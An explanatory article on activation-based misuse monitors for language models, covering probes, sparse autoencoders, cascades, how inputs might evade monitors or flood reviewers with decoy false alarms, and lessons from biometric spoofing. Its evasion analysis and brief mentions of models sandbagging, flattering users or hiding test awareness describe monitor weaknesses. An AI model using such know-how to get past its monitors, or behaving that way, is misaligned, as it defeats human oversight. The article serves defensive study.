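# Can crafted inputs fool safety monitors that read an AI model's activations?

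## What is an activation-based safety monitor, and who uses one?

An activation-based safety monitor is a small program that checks for misuse of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It reads the model's activations rather than its text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while working on a request. The monitor flags a request when its activations resemble those that harmful requests have produced before. Several AI developers now run such monitors, mostly to catch people seeking help with things like breaking into a computer network or making a chemical weapon.

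Trying to fool such a monitor is much like holding a fake finger to a fingerprint reader, a problem that makers of biometric systems have dealt with for more than two decades. In both cases, the attacker chooses what to give the system to measure. How much control this gives the attacker depends on exactly what the monitor measures.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits a language model's input into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer does arithmetic on every token's list and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The list for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, but after some layers it differs depending on whether the sentence has been about rivers or loans. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list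 to choose the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

The lists of numbers at each layer are the model's activations. The model computes new activations for every token, while its parameters, the billions of numbers that the developer set during training, stay the same from one request to the next. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, or about 188,000 numbers per token.

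Researchers interpret activations geometrically, because nobody can make sense of the raw numbers by looking at them. A list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A direction in that space is like north-east on a map. For many concepts, researchers have found a direction along which the activations lie further out when the text involves that concept.

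Goodfire, which sells tools for studying the insides of AI models, gives an example in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Its researchers wanted to detect cheating by AI agents, such as copying an answer key instead of solving the problem. They used a method called difference in means on simple synthetic code examples. The method averages the activations over examples that contain the behaviour and over examples that don't, then subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. To interpret the direction, the researchers looked up which passages of internet text lay furthest along it. One was about manufacturers who build computers to be fast on speed tests but slow in actual use. This passage is unrelated to the code examples but describes gaming a metric, so the direction seems to track something broader than the examples it came from. However, a few top-scoring passages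 aren't enough to establish what else lies along the direction.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small activation monitor that developers train on labelled examples, and the simplest kind is linear. For each token it computes a score:

s = w · x + b

Here x is the token's activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number that shifts the result up or down. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number in x by the matching number in w and adds up the products. Geometrically, w is a direction, and w · x measures how far the activation lies along it. Training uses many texts labeled "harmful" or "harmless" and adjusts w and b until the harmful ones score high and the harmless ones score low.

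A text has many tokens, so the probe needs some way to combine their scores. The baseline that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe takes the average over all n tokens:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

If S is above a threshold, the monitor flags the text.

Suppose, to keep the sums short, that a model has activations of only three numbers, and that training has produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The threshold is 0.5. A user types "Write a phishing email", and for simplicity each word is one token. (The numbers are invented.)

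| Token | Activation x | w · x | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.3 | −1.3 |
| a | (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.2 | −1.2 |
| phishing | (2.1, 0.3, 1.0) | 4.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 4.4 | 3.4 |
| email | (1.5, 0.4, 0.8) | 3.0 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 3.0 | 2.0 |

The scores add up to 2.9, the average is 0.725, and the monitor flags the request. Another user types "Write a birthday email". The first two tokens have the same activations as before, because the model reads from left to right and both requests start with the same two words. "Birthday" might score −1.2, and "email" might score −0.8, down from 2.0 in the first request. The average is −1.125, so the monitor lets the request through. The probe scores "email" differently in the two requests because the token's activation carries the context of the words before it, whereas a filter that searched for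 forbidden words would give "email" the same weight in both.

Most probes in use also pass the score through a logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 (0.725 becomes about 0.67) without changing the order of the scores. Some produce scores before the text ends. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on averages over a sliding window of 16 tokens and use a running average in operation, so the monitor can intervene while the model is still writing its answer.

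### Misses and false alarms

A monitor's false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. Suppose that, in the example above, a security trainer's request to explain phishing to new staff scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the request, which is a false positive. A threshold of 0.7 would let it through and still catch the phishing email at 0.725, but it would also miss any harmful input that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

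Either rate is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the testers used. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the probe they selected for further study on several kinds of prompt about computer security. It missed 8.58 percent of short attack prompts. It flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary harmless prompts and 6.71 percent of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known breach happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job by reading the text, also missed 8.58 percent of short attacks. It flagged fewer of the ordinary prompts (0.3 percent) but about twice as many of the lookalikes (14.09 percent).

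A false positive rate of 0.7 percent produces many false alarms on a service with many users. Suppose that one request in ten thousand is harmful. Among a million requests, a monitor with the rates just given would catch about 91 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 7,000 harmless ones. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A developer who sets a threshold this way accepts that the monitor will miss some harmful requests even when nobody is trying to fool it.

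### Other ways to read activations

A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it has trouble when two signs are each harmless alone and suspicious only together. A non-linear probe handles such cases by putting a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) between the activations and the final score. This network has more weights to train than a linear probe but is still tiny compared with the model it monitors.

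An attention probe changes how the tokens count. The plain average gives each token the same weight, so a short harmful passage can drown in a long harmless text, and Kramár and colleagues found that their averaged linear probe missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts. An attention probe learns a second list of weights, q, which determines how much each token matters. In its simplest form the score is

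S = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ)

where v plays the part that w played before, and the shares aⱼ add up to 1. A token that lies far along q gets a large share of the total. Another option is to give the probe a memory. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a recurrent probe from the company Reflection AI that updates a compact summary of the conversation at each token, so that a score can reflect what the user wrote several messages earlier. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters. The model that it guards, Beam, has 501 billion.

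Unlike these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of the thing to detect. It is a separate network that learns to break each activation down into a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and to rebuild the activation by adding them together. Each entry is a direction, which researchers call a feature. A person or another AI model then has to decide what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A monitor can use these features in place of the raw numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues mention earlier classifiers that do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that features are sometimes difficult to interpret and that the dictionary can have gaps in unpredictable places. If no feature exists for some kind of harm, a monitor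 built on features has little information for detecting it.

Researchers at Anthropic built a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild the activation. After training, the pair recovers between 60 and 80 percent of the variation in the activations. In one test, the model was writing a rhyming couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot. At the end of the first line, the description already mentioned "rabbit" as the upcoming rhyme. When the researchers edited the description to mention a mouse and fed the corresponding change back into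 the model, the rhyme changed about half the time. This is reasonable evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

The descriptions also contain invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a particular king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such errors usually keep to the right theme, and they advise looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. The errors are a bigger problem for an automatic system that has to decide within a second whether to block a customer than for an investigator who has time to check. The translation also takes a lot of compute, because a full-sized language model has to write a paragraph for each activation it explains.

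### Why developers want them

The alternative to an activation monitor is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first one's inputs and outputs. Text monitors can be very good, but they have to process the whole conversation again. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this could as much as double the cost of running the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed, so the only extra computation is the probe's own.

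Cunningham and colleagues calculate the difference in computation for Google's open model Gemma 3. A linear probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation value. They assume 46 layers with 4,096 values each, which gives 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand operations per token. A separate text classifier the size of the smallest model in their comparison, with 4 billion parameters, needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token. That is roughly 21,000 times as many operations as the probe, even though the classifier is much smaller than the model it would monitor.

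Counting operations leaves out the work of moving activations from the model to the probe while the service is running. Alfano and colleagues found that, with 64 users at once, their probe reduced the model's output speed by 0.6 percent when the probe had an additional graphics processor to itself.

The evidence on accuracy is less clear. Alfano and colleagues write that probes on their own are known to be less accurate than classifiers based on language models, but the probe they built detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages in their test set, while a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7 percent. Both were set to flag at most 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless conversations. However, the probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages made for this purpose, and the result might be different for a text monitor with the same training.

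Most developers combine the two in a cascade, where a monitor that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive classifier. This also resolves many of the 7,000 false alarms in the calculation above, since a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check. Google's version has two thresholds. The monitor passes requests that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model for a decision. Kramár and colleagues found that this cascade could miss fewer attacks than the language model alone while using the language model on fewer than a tenth of requests.

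Changes in the models are another reason for the interest in activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability researchers had moved towards work that can help safety soon. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may catch less over time.

### Who runs them

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. Their study covers only cyberattacks and only the user's input, so it includes no measurements for a monitor that also covers the model's answer.

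Anthropic's published system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange, question and answer together. When its score passes the threshold, a classifier made from a smaller Claude model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scores live requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic. The full system would have refused 0.05 percent of the traffic, so it would have allowed about 99 in 100 of the escalated requests.

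Anthropic has used its tool for translating activations into sentences for a different job, auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool turned up cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up their findings with independent methods, which seems right given the invented details. An audit leaves time for such checks, but monitoring live traffic doesn't.

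OpenAI uses activation probes as the first of several layers of monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists the probes as "Layer 0", followed by a reviewer based on a language model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, the probes check every token the model generates and pass on anything that looks worrying. The system monitors OpenAI's internal traffic to catch AI agents that take unauthorised actions. OpenAI treats outside use of its Astra model separately, so the list is good evidence that the company uses probes first to check its own agents, but much weaker evidence of how it monitors customers' requests.

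### Who the attacker is

The attacker considered here is an outsider who types the prompt or uploads the document but has no access to the model's parameters or the computers it runs on. A model that learns to hide its internal states from a probe is a different threat. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, notes that neither Google's nor Anthropic's misuse probes address that threat.

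An outside attacker evades the monitor when a harmful request gets a low score and the model still carries it out well enough to be useful. A low score alone isn't enough, because a harmless request, such as one for a birthday email, also gets one. The attacker has to achieve both results with a single input, and the monitor reads the same activations that the model uses to carry out the request.

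## Why can an input change what a monitor reads without changing what the model does?

A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along one direction. But activations can vary in thousands of directions, and the model may use any of them to carry out a request. Two inputs can therefore lead to the same answer but get very different scores if their activations differ along the probe's direction and match in whatever the model needs for the task.

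### How far away is the threshold?

When an activation x shifts, the probe's score s = w · x + b changes by w times the shift. For a shift of a given length, the score falls most if the shift points exactly opposite to w. It then falls by ‖w‖ for each unit of length, where ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The shortest shift that brings the score down to the threshold t therefore has length

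(s − t) / ‖w‖

*DeepFool* (2015), a paper on image classifiers, uses this distance to measure how robust a linear classifier is. The formula also works for a probe that averages over tokens, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average activation.

Suppose a harmful request scores 2, the threshold is 0 and ‖w‖ is 0.5. The distance to the threshold is then 2 / 0.5 = 4. If the activation has a length of 80, a shift of 4 is 5 percent of that length. If the activation consists of 4,096 numbers, a typical number is about 1.25, and the shift changes each one by about 0.06. If the weights are all about the same size, each change lowers the score by only about 0.0005, but all 4,096 changes together lower it by 2.

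The changes in a well-aimed shift add up because they all push the score the same way. In a random shift, about half raise the score and the rest lower it, so they mostly cancel. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that to cross a classifier's threshold, a random shift has to be roughly √d times as long as the best-aimed one, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions the factor is 64, so a random shift would need a length of about 256, more than three times the length of the activation itself. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a factor of at least 15 for an example with 2,500 dimensions. A probe's score can therefore stay very steady across ordinary variations of a text even if a small, well-aimed shift would push it across the threshold.

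Adding more probes gives limited protection. A hundred linear probes on the same layer read at most 100 directions out of 4,096, and the activation can change in the remaining 3,996 without affecting any score. To get past all the probes, the activation has to cross 100 thresholds at once, and some shift will always do this unless one probe's direction is a combination of the others. If the directions are perpendicular and each threshold is 4 away, then by Pythagoras' theorem k probes require a shift of 4 × √k. Probes trained on the same examples probably point in similar directions, so a shorter shift would be enough.

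Fawzi and colleagues also cover the case in between, where the attacker can choose the shift's direction but only within m randomly chosen dimensions. The shift must then be about √(d/m) times as long as the best one. The table applies these formulas to the example.

| Shift | Length needed | Share of the activation's length |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed, one probe | 4 | 5% |
| Aimed, 10 perpendicular probes | 12.6 | 16% |
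| Aimed, 100 perpendicular probes | 40 | 50% |
| Aimed within 41 random dimensions (1%), one probe | about 40 | 50% |
| One random direction, one probe | about 256 | 320% |

Non-linear probes have curved boundaries, but Fawzi and colleagues proved similar bounds for those as long as the boundary doesn't curve too much.

### Which activations can text produce?

The calculation so far is for an attacker who can set the activations directly. An outsider can only write text, which limits which activations they can produce, though it is hard to say by how much.

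*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely moves a model's activations to a point that no prompt can produce. In steering, someone with access to the model's internals adds a fixed list of numbers to its activations to change its behaviour. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but the space of activations is continuous. Almost every point in that space therefore corresponds to no prompt. Even if someone chooses the added numbers so that one token's activation matches that of a real prompt, the match almost surely breaks at the next token.

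The proof assumes that the functions inside the model are smooth, that training started from ordinary random parameters, and that the computer's arithmetic is exact, though real computers round numbers. In experiments on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the researchers found no prompt that reproduced the steered activations.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a monitor can't be fooled, because it is about exact matches and an attacker doesn't need one. Any activation on the harmless side of the threshold gets past the probe. An attacker also has many prompts to choose from, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports that text alone can reproduce the behaviour that steering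 causes, with a loss that depends on the concept.

The other part of the restriction rests on measurements of intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a set of activations varies locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though it sits in a three-dimensional room. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimated intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 numbers per activation. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) found that activations occupied 1 to 3 percent of the available dimensions in six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

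If text could move activations only within 38 random dimensions out of 4,096, the shift in the example would have to be about ten times as long, or half the length of the activation. The actual factor is probably smaller. A probe learns its direction from differences between real texts, so that direction should lie partly along the directions in which texts vary. Also, the set of activations that text can produce is low-dimensional only locally, and as a whole it curves through many more dimensions. These measurements make it plausible that having to use text restricts an attacker considerably, but they don't establish a minimum distance to any probe's threshold.

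### The model still has to do the task

The harmful answer an attacker wants also produces activations. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to refuse more reliably, examined the signs of harm in activations, mainly in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to compute one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In some of the later layers, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so an input can move the activations along one without moving them along the other.

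The researchers then examined prompts that had succeeded in getting harmful answers. Some of these prompts looked harmless along the harmfulness direction, but the signs of harm returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly for most kinds of prompt and more weakly for one. A monitor that also reads activations during the answer therefore has a second chance to catch a request it missed in the prompt. This finding comes from particular models and from prompts that were written to get past the model's refusals rather than a probe, so it doesn't prove that every harmful answer leaves such signs.

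Changing an input can also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two disguises from a family of attacks that had worked against Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. They gave Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The model answered 74.2 percent correctly without a disguise, 32.3 percent under the first disguise, and 49 percent under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25 percent. The first disguise therefore removed about 85 percent of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half. Because of the gap between the two, Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

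Those older classifiers read text, and they checked the question and the answer separately. A disguise that hides meaning from a separate classifier tends to make the text harder for the guarded model to understand too, which would explain the losses. An activation monitor reads what the guarded model has computed, so the disguise may not help at all once the model has worked out the hidden meaning. But an input that lowers a probe's score might leave the text clear, and then the model's performance need not drop. The two figures are good evidence that disguises can make a model perform much worse, but they don't measure how much performance is lost when an input evades an activation monitor.

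### Does the probe read harm or the usual wording?

Training a probe does not guarantee that its direction represents harm. If most of the harmful examples are short commands and most of the harmless ones are long questions, a direction for short commands separates them as well as a direction for harm would. The score then correlates with harm but is not caused by it, so a harmful request written as a long question gets a low score while the model performs the task just as well.

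*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes classified more than 98 percent of test prompts correctly when the prompts came from the same collections as the training data, but they were much less accurate on new collections. One probe for Gemma-3-27b recognised none of the harmful prompts in a widely used benchmark.

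To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these harmless sentences. In the worst case, a probe let through only 8 percent of them. When the language model rephrased the harmless sentences, the probes tested on the new versions let through 83 to 100 percent, so the sentence pattern had evidently caused most of the false alarms. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases also did nearly as well as the probes on the original test.

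These were basic probes trained on small public datasets, and a company with a million carefully chosen examples can train better ones. Still, a high score on test data that resembles the training data is poor evidence that a probe has learned to detect harm itself.

Other studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold the developer sets.

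*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as parts of the model's instructions or written reasoning, cut the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the test with no text removed. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, compared with 0.89, and chance would give 0.5.

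Sandbagging and sycophancy are model behaviors, whereas misuse starts with a user's request. A request has to specify what the model should do, so some evidence of its purpose will remain, but it may be able to avoid the particular words a probe relies on. *The Illusion of Intent* found that removing the most telling words cut the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the probes ranked most pairs the wrong way round, so they were relying on something that now pointed in the opposite direction. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found a similar weakness in probes that supposedly detect whether a model knows it is being tested, which mostly responded to the typical format of test questions.

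Researchers can test whether a direction plays a causal role by changing the activations along it and seeing whether the model behaves differently, as Anthropic's researchers did with the rhyming couplet. But even a direction that plays a causal role may be of little use against an attacker. Chua and colleagues describe earlier work in which removing the refusal direction stopped models from refusing. That direction helps cause refusals, but the model can write a harmful answer without it. Evading a probe interferes with the harmful task only if the probe reads something the model needs for that task, and none of these studies shows that a misuse probe does.

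### Features that switch on and off

Sparse-autoencoder features have a further weakness, because each one is either on or off. The autoencoder computes a raw value for every feature, then sets most of them to zero. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe two methods they used for this at OpenAI. TopK keeps only the k largest values, in their case 64 out of about half a million for each token. JumpReLU keeps every value above a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 1, a feature at 1.02 keeps its value, while a feature at 0.98 drops to zero. Under TopK, a feature can switch off even when its own value hasn't changed, because another feature's value has risen above it.

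Features can still be useful for monitoring. Tillman and Mossing found that probes using each feature's highest value across the text did better than probes on raw activations. But small changes in wording can switch many features off, even when nobody is trying to fool the monitor.

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to short sentences about objects, such as "yellow" to a sentence about a shovel. Typically, between 20 and 60 percent of the features active on the noun switched off, although one would expect them to stay on and be joined by features for the adjective. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced a single word with a synonym, and the overlap between the active features before and after fell by about 30 percent.

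A monitor usually depends on a few particular features, though, and these may be steadier than the whole set. Li and colleagues also followed individual features that were very strongly or very weakly active, and no synonym switched any of them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. When they paraphrased texts, 94.1 percent of the active features closest to the TopK cutoff switched off, compared with 0.6 percent of those furthest above it.

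Rare features tend to lie close to the cutoff. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, features that were active between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time survived a paraphrase in about 59 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the size of the autoencoder, compared with 96 to 99.8 percent for common features. The comparison left out features active less than 0.5 percent of the time, and a feature for something like nerve agents would probably be that rare.

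A feature with a clear meaning can also be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and checked whether the feature responded. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges found that the texts that failed to activate a feature were nearly always a good match for it. Features in larger dictionaries responded to fewer of the new texts on average, so adding features to close gaps in a dictionary can make its features less reliable.

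Linear probes have no such switch and seem steadier. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the same models' activations and tested them on inputs chosen to disturb the features. The false negative rate for harmful prompts rose by at most 2.3 percentage points. But those inputs targeted the features, not the probes, and the geometry above suggests that a probe will easily withstand a shift that isn't aimed at it.

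### Harmless inputs that set off the monitor

The distance formula also applies to false alarms. A harmless request that scores −2 is as far from a threshold of 0 as a harmful one that scores 2. Causing a false alarm is easier than evading the monitor, since the input doesn't have to make the model do anything useful.

A few alarming words can be enough to make a monitor flag a harmless prompt. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless test prompts such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Google's misuse probe flagged a far smaller share of the harmless prompts resembling misuse that it was tested on. The two results aren't directly comparable because the prompts were different, but better training data probably accounts for some of the gap. The way a monitor combines its token scores also matters. Cunningham and colleagues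 average scores over a sliding window partly because a single token with an extremely high score could otherwise cause an entire text to be flagged.

False alarms become a security problem if someone produces them on purpose. Suppose a monitor normally sends 500 requests a day to human reviewers, and a group of users submits 10,000 harmless prompts full of alarming words. If the monitor flags 40 percent of them, the reviewers get 4,000 more cases. Almost nine in ten requests in their queue are then decoys, and a real attack could wait days for review.

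A cascade's second check can dismiss most of the decoys before a person sees them, but it takes computing power. In an earlier Anthropic cascade without probes, the first stage passed on about 10 percent of the traffic, and checking it used roughly 23 percent of the system's total computing power. If decoys doubled the amount of traffic passed on, the total would rise by about 23 percent.

The developer could also raise the threshold until the queue is manageable again, which would make evasion easier. In the example with a score of 2 and ‖w‖ of 0.5, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the distance the attacker must cover from 4 to 2.

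## What did biometrics learn from two decades of fakes?

A biometric system recognises people by physical traits such as fingerprints, faces or voices. Researchers have tested these systems against fakes since the late 1990s. Their main finding is that a detector can catch nearly all fakes of the kinds in its training data and still miss most fakes made in a new way. The exceptions help to show when to trust a detector's test results.

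### Gelatin fingers

Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, tested gelatin fingers on 11 fingerprint devices. Some had optical sensors and others had capacitive ones, which measure small electrical differences across the skin. The researchers copied some prints directly from live fingers and others from marks left on glass. The devices accepted the gelatin fingers at "extremely high rates".

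Until then, protections against artificial fingers had appeared only in patents, and manufacturers usually didn't say whether their products contained any. A buyer could find out how well a fingerprint reader told people apart, but could infer little from this about how well it rejected fakes. A good copy has the same ridges as the original, so comparing ridges more accurately doesn't help a reader reject it.

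### Eight places to attack

A fake finger is only one means of attack. A year earlier, three researchers at IBM, Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), had outlined eight points where a biometric system can be attacked, in *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength*. In a biometric system, a sensor captures a sample, such as a picture of a fingerprint. A feature extractor turns the picture into a compact description, typically a list of the places where ridges end or split. A matcher compares this description with a template stored when the person enrolled, and passes the result to whatever the system protects, such as a bank account or a door.

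| Point | Where | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor | Shows it a fake or altered trait |
| 2 | Link from sensor to feature extractor | Replaces the captured sample, for example with an old recording |
| 3 | Feature extractor | Makes it put out a description of the attacker's choice |
| 4 | Link from feature extractor to matcher | Swaps the description on its way |
| 5 | Matcher | Makes it put out a false score |
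| 6 | Database of templates | Adds, changes or deletes a template |
| 7 | Link from database to matcher | Changes a template on its way |
| 8 | Link from matcher to application | Overrides the result |

An attack at the first point requires no access to the system's software or connections. Attacks at all the other points require control over something behind the sensor. An outsider who can only type prompts into a language model also lacks that kind of control.

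Later versions of the map have more points. Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002), in *Biometrics 101*, counted 11, adding the protected application, the enrolment process and the link from enrolment to the database. Enrolment matters because someone who registers under a false identity no longer needs a fake. But they considered the greatest threat to be fake or previously recorded traits, presented physically or electronically (points 1 and 2).

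### When the attacker owns the camera

Standards now treat these two points separately. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows something to the sensor (point 1). In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the sensor's data before it reaches the feature extractor (point 2). The international standard on presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107, doesn't cover injection.

This gap mattered less when the sensor was fixed to a wall and watched by a guard. Now a bank may ask new customers to verify their identity by filming their face at home, so the camera, computer and software all belong to the person being checked. An attacker can install a virtual webcam, a program that imitates a camera, and use it to submit a deepfake video of the victim. This is harder on a phone than on a computer, but still possible.

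ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a proposal for a new standard, describes two kinds of defence. One tries to stop the injection, for example by detecting virtual cameras or by encrypting and signing the data on its way from the sensor. The other examines the sample, either for traces of manipulation, such as unnatural blur around the mouth, or for the right response to a challenge. For example, the system can ask the user to turn their head, or change the camera's focus and check that the picture changes accordingly. The proposal recommends using both kinds, so that an attacker needs a way to inject data as well as a sample good enough to pass.

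Challenges may lose their value as fakes improve. Bolle and colleagues recommended them in 2002, but warned that advances in speech software already provided tools for attacking voice systems that ask the user to say a particular phrase. The 2024 proposal lists live deepfakes among the samples an attacker might inject.

The French standards body AFNOR submitted the proposal, ISO/IEC 25456, and members of the international committee could vote on it from 1 October to 24 December 2024. Its timetable runs to July 2027. The European standards body CEN covers the same subject in a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099. Standards for injection are therefore coming more than two decades after the map that identified the problem.

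### Why "liveness" was too narrow

The first remedy for gelatin fingers was liveness detection, which checks whether the finger on the sensor belongs to a living person. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two types of detector. Hardware-based detectors add sensors for signs of life such as sweat or blood pressure. Software-based detectors look for differences between real and artificial fingers in the ordinary fingerprint image. Early software-based detectors used properties that engineers picked by hand, such as texture. Most newer ones are neural networks that learn the differences from labelled examples, much as a probe does.

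Some attacks involve no lifeless object. In *Presentation Attack Detection*, a talk by the convenor of an ISO working group on biometrics, Busch (2024) gives the example of someone who uses makeup to look like another person. A liveness check doesn't help because the face is alive, and makeup alone isn't evidence of an attack because honest users wear it too. Busch also describes a person who altered their own fingerprint to avoid being recognized. The standard calls this person an identity concealer and the makeup wearer an impostor. A user who wants a harmful request to look harmless is more like the concealer.

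The standard therefore uses the term "presentation attack detection", which covers anything that someone presents to a sensor to interfere with the system. The broader term also makes the task harder to define, because no single physical sign shows an intention to deceive in the way that a pulse shows that someone is alive.

### Fakes from new materials

The best record of how well detectors have performed is LivDet, a fingerprint competition that the University of Cagliari in Italy and Clarkson University in the United States started in 2009. It takes place every two years. The organisers usually give each team pictures of real and fake fingers for training, then test the submitted detectors on pictures the teams haven't seen.

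The table gives the averages that Micheletto and colleagues report for the three best detectors of each edition up to 2021. The standard's abbreviations for the two error rates are APCER and BPCER.

| Edition | Fakes accepted as real (APCER) | Real fingers rejected (BPCER) | Materials of the fakes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 12.47% | 22.03% | Known |
| 2011 | 26.97% | 23.52% | Known |
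| 2013 | 21.55% | 6.26% | Known |
| 2015 | 6.89% | 5.94% | Some new |
| 2017 | 4.97% | 4.99% | All new |
| 2019 | 4.75% | 4.15% | All new |
| 2021 | 27.02% | 1.10% | All new |

The first three editions used much the same materials, such as gelatin, silicone and Play-Doh. The organisers came to suspect that teams were tuning their detectors to these materials. A real attacker can choose any material, so in 2015 the organisers added materials to the test that weren't in the training data. From 2017, none of the test materials appeared in the training data.

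Error rates fell at this point and stayed low for three editions, though they should have risen if the detectors had only memorised materials. This is the best evidence in the series that detectors can learn something general about fakes. Better technology is probably one reason for the lower error rates, since the 2015 winner used a deep neural network and other teams soon did the same.

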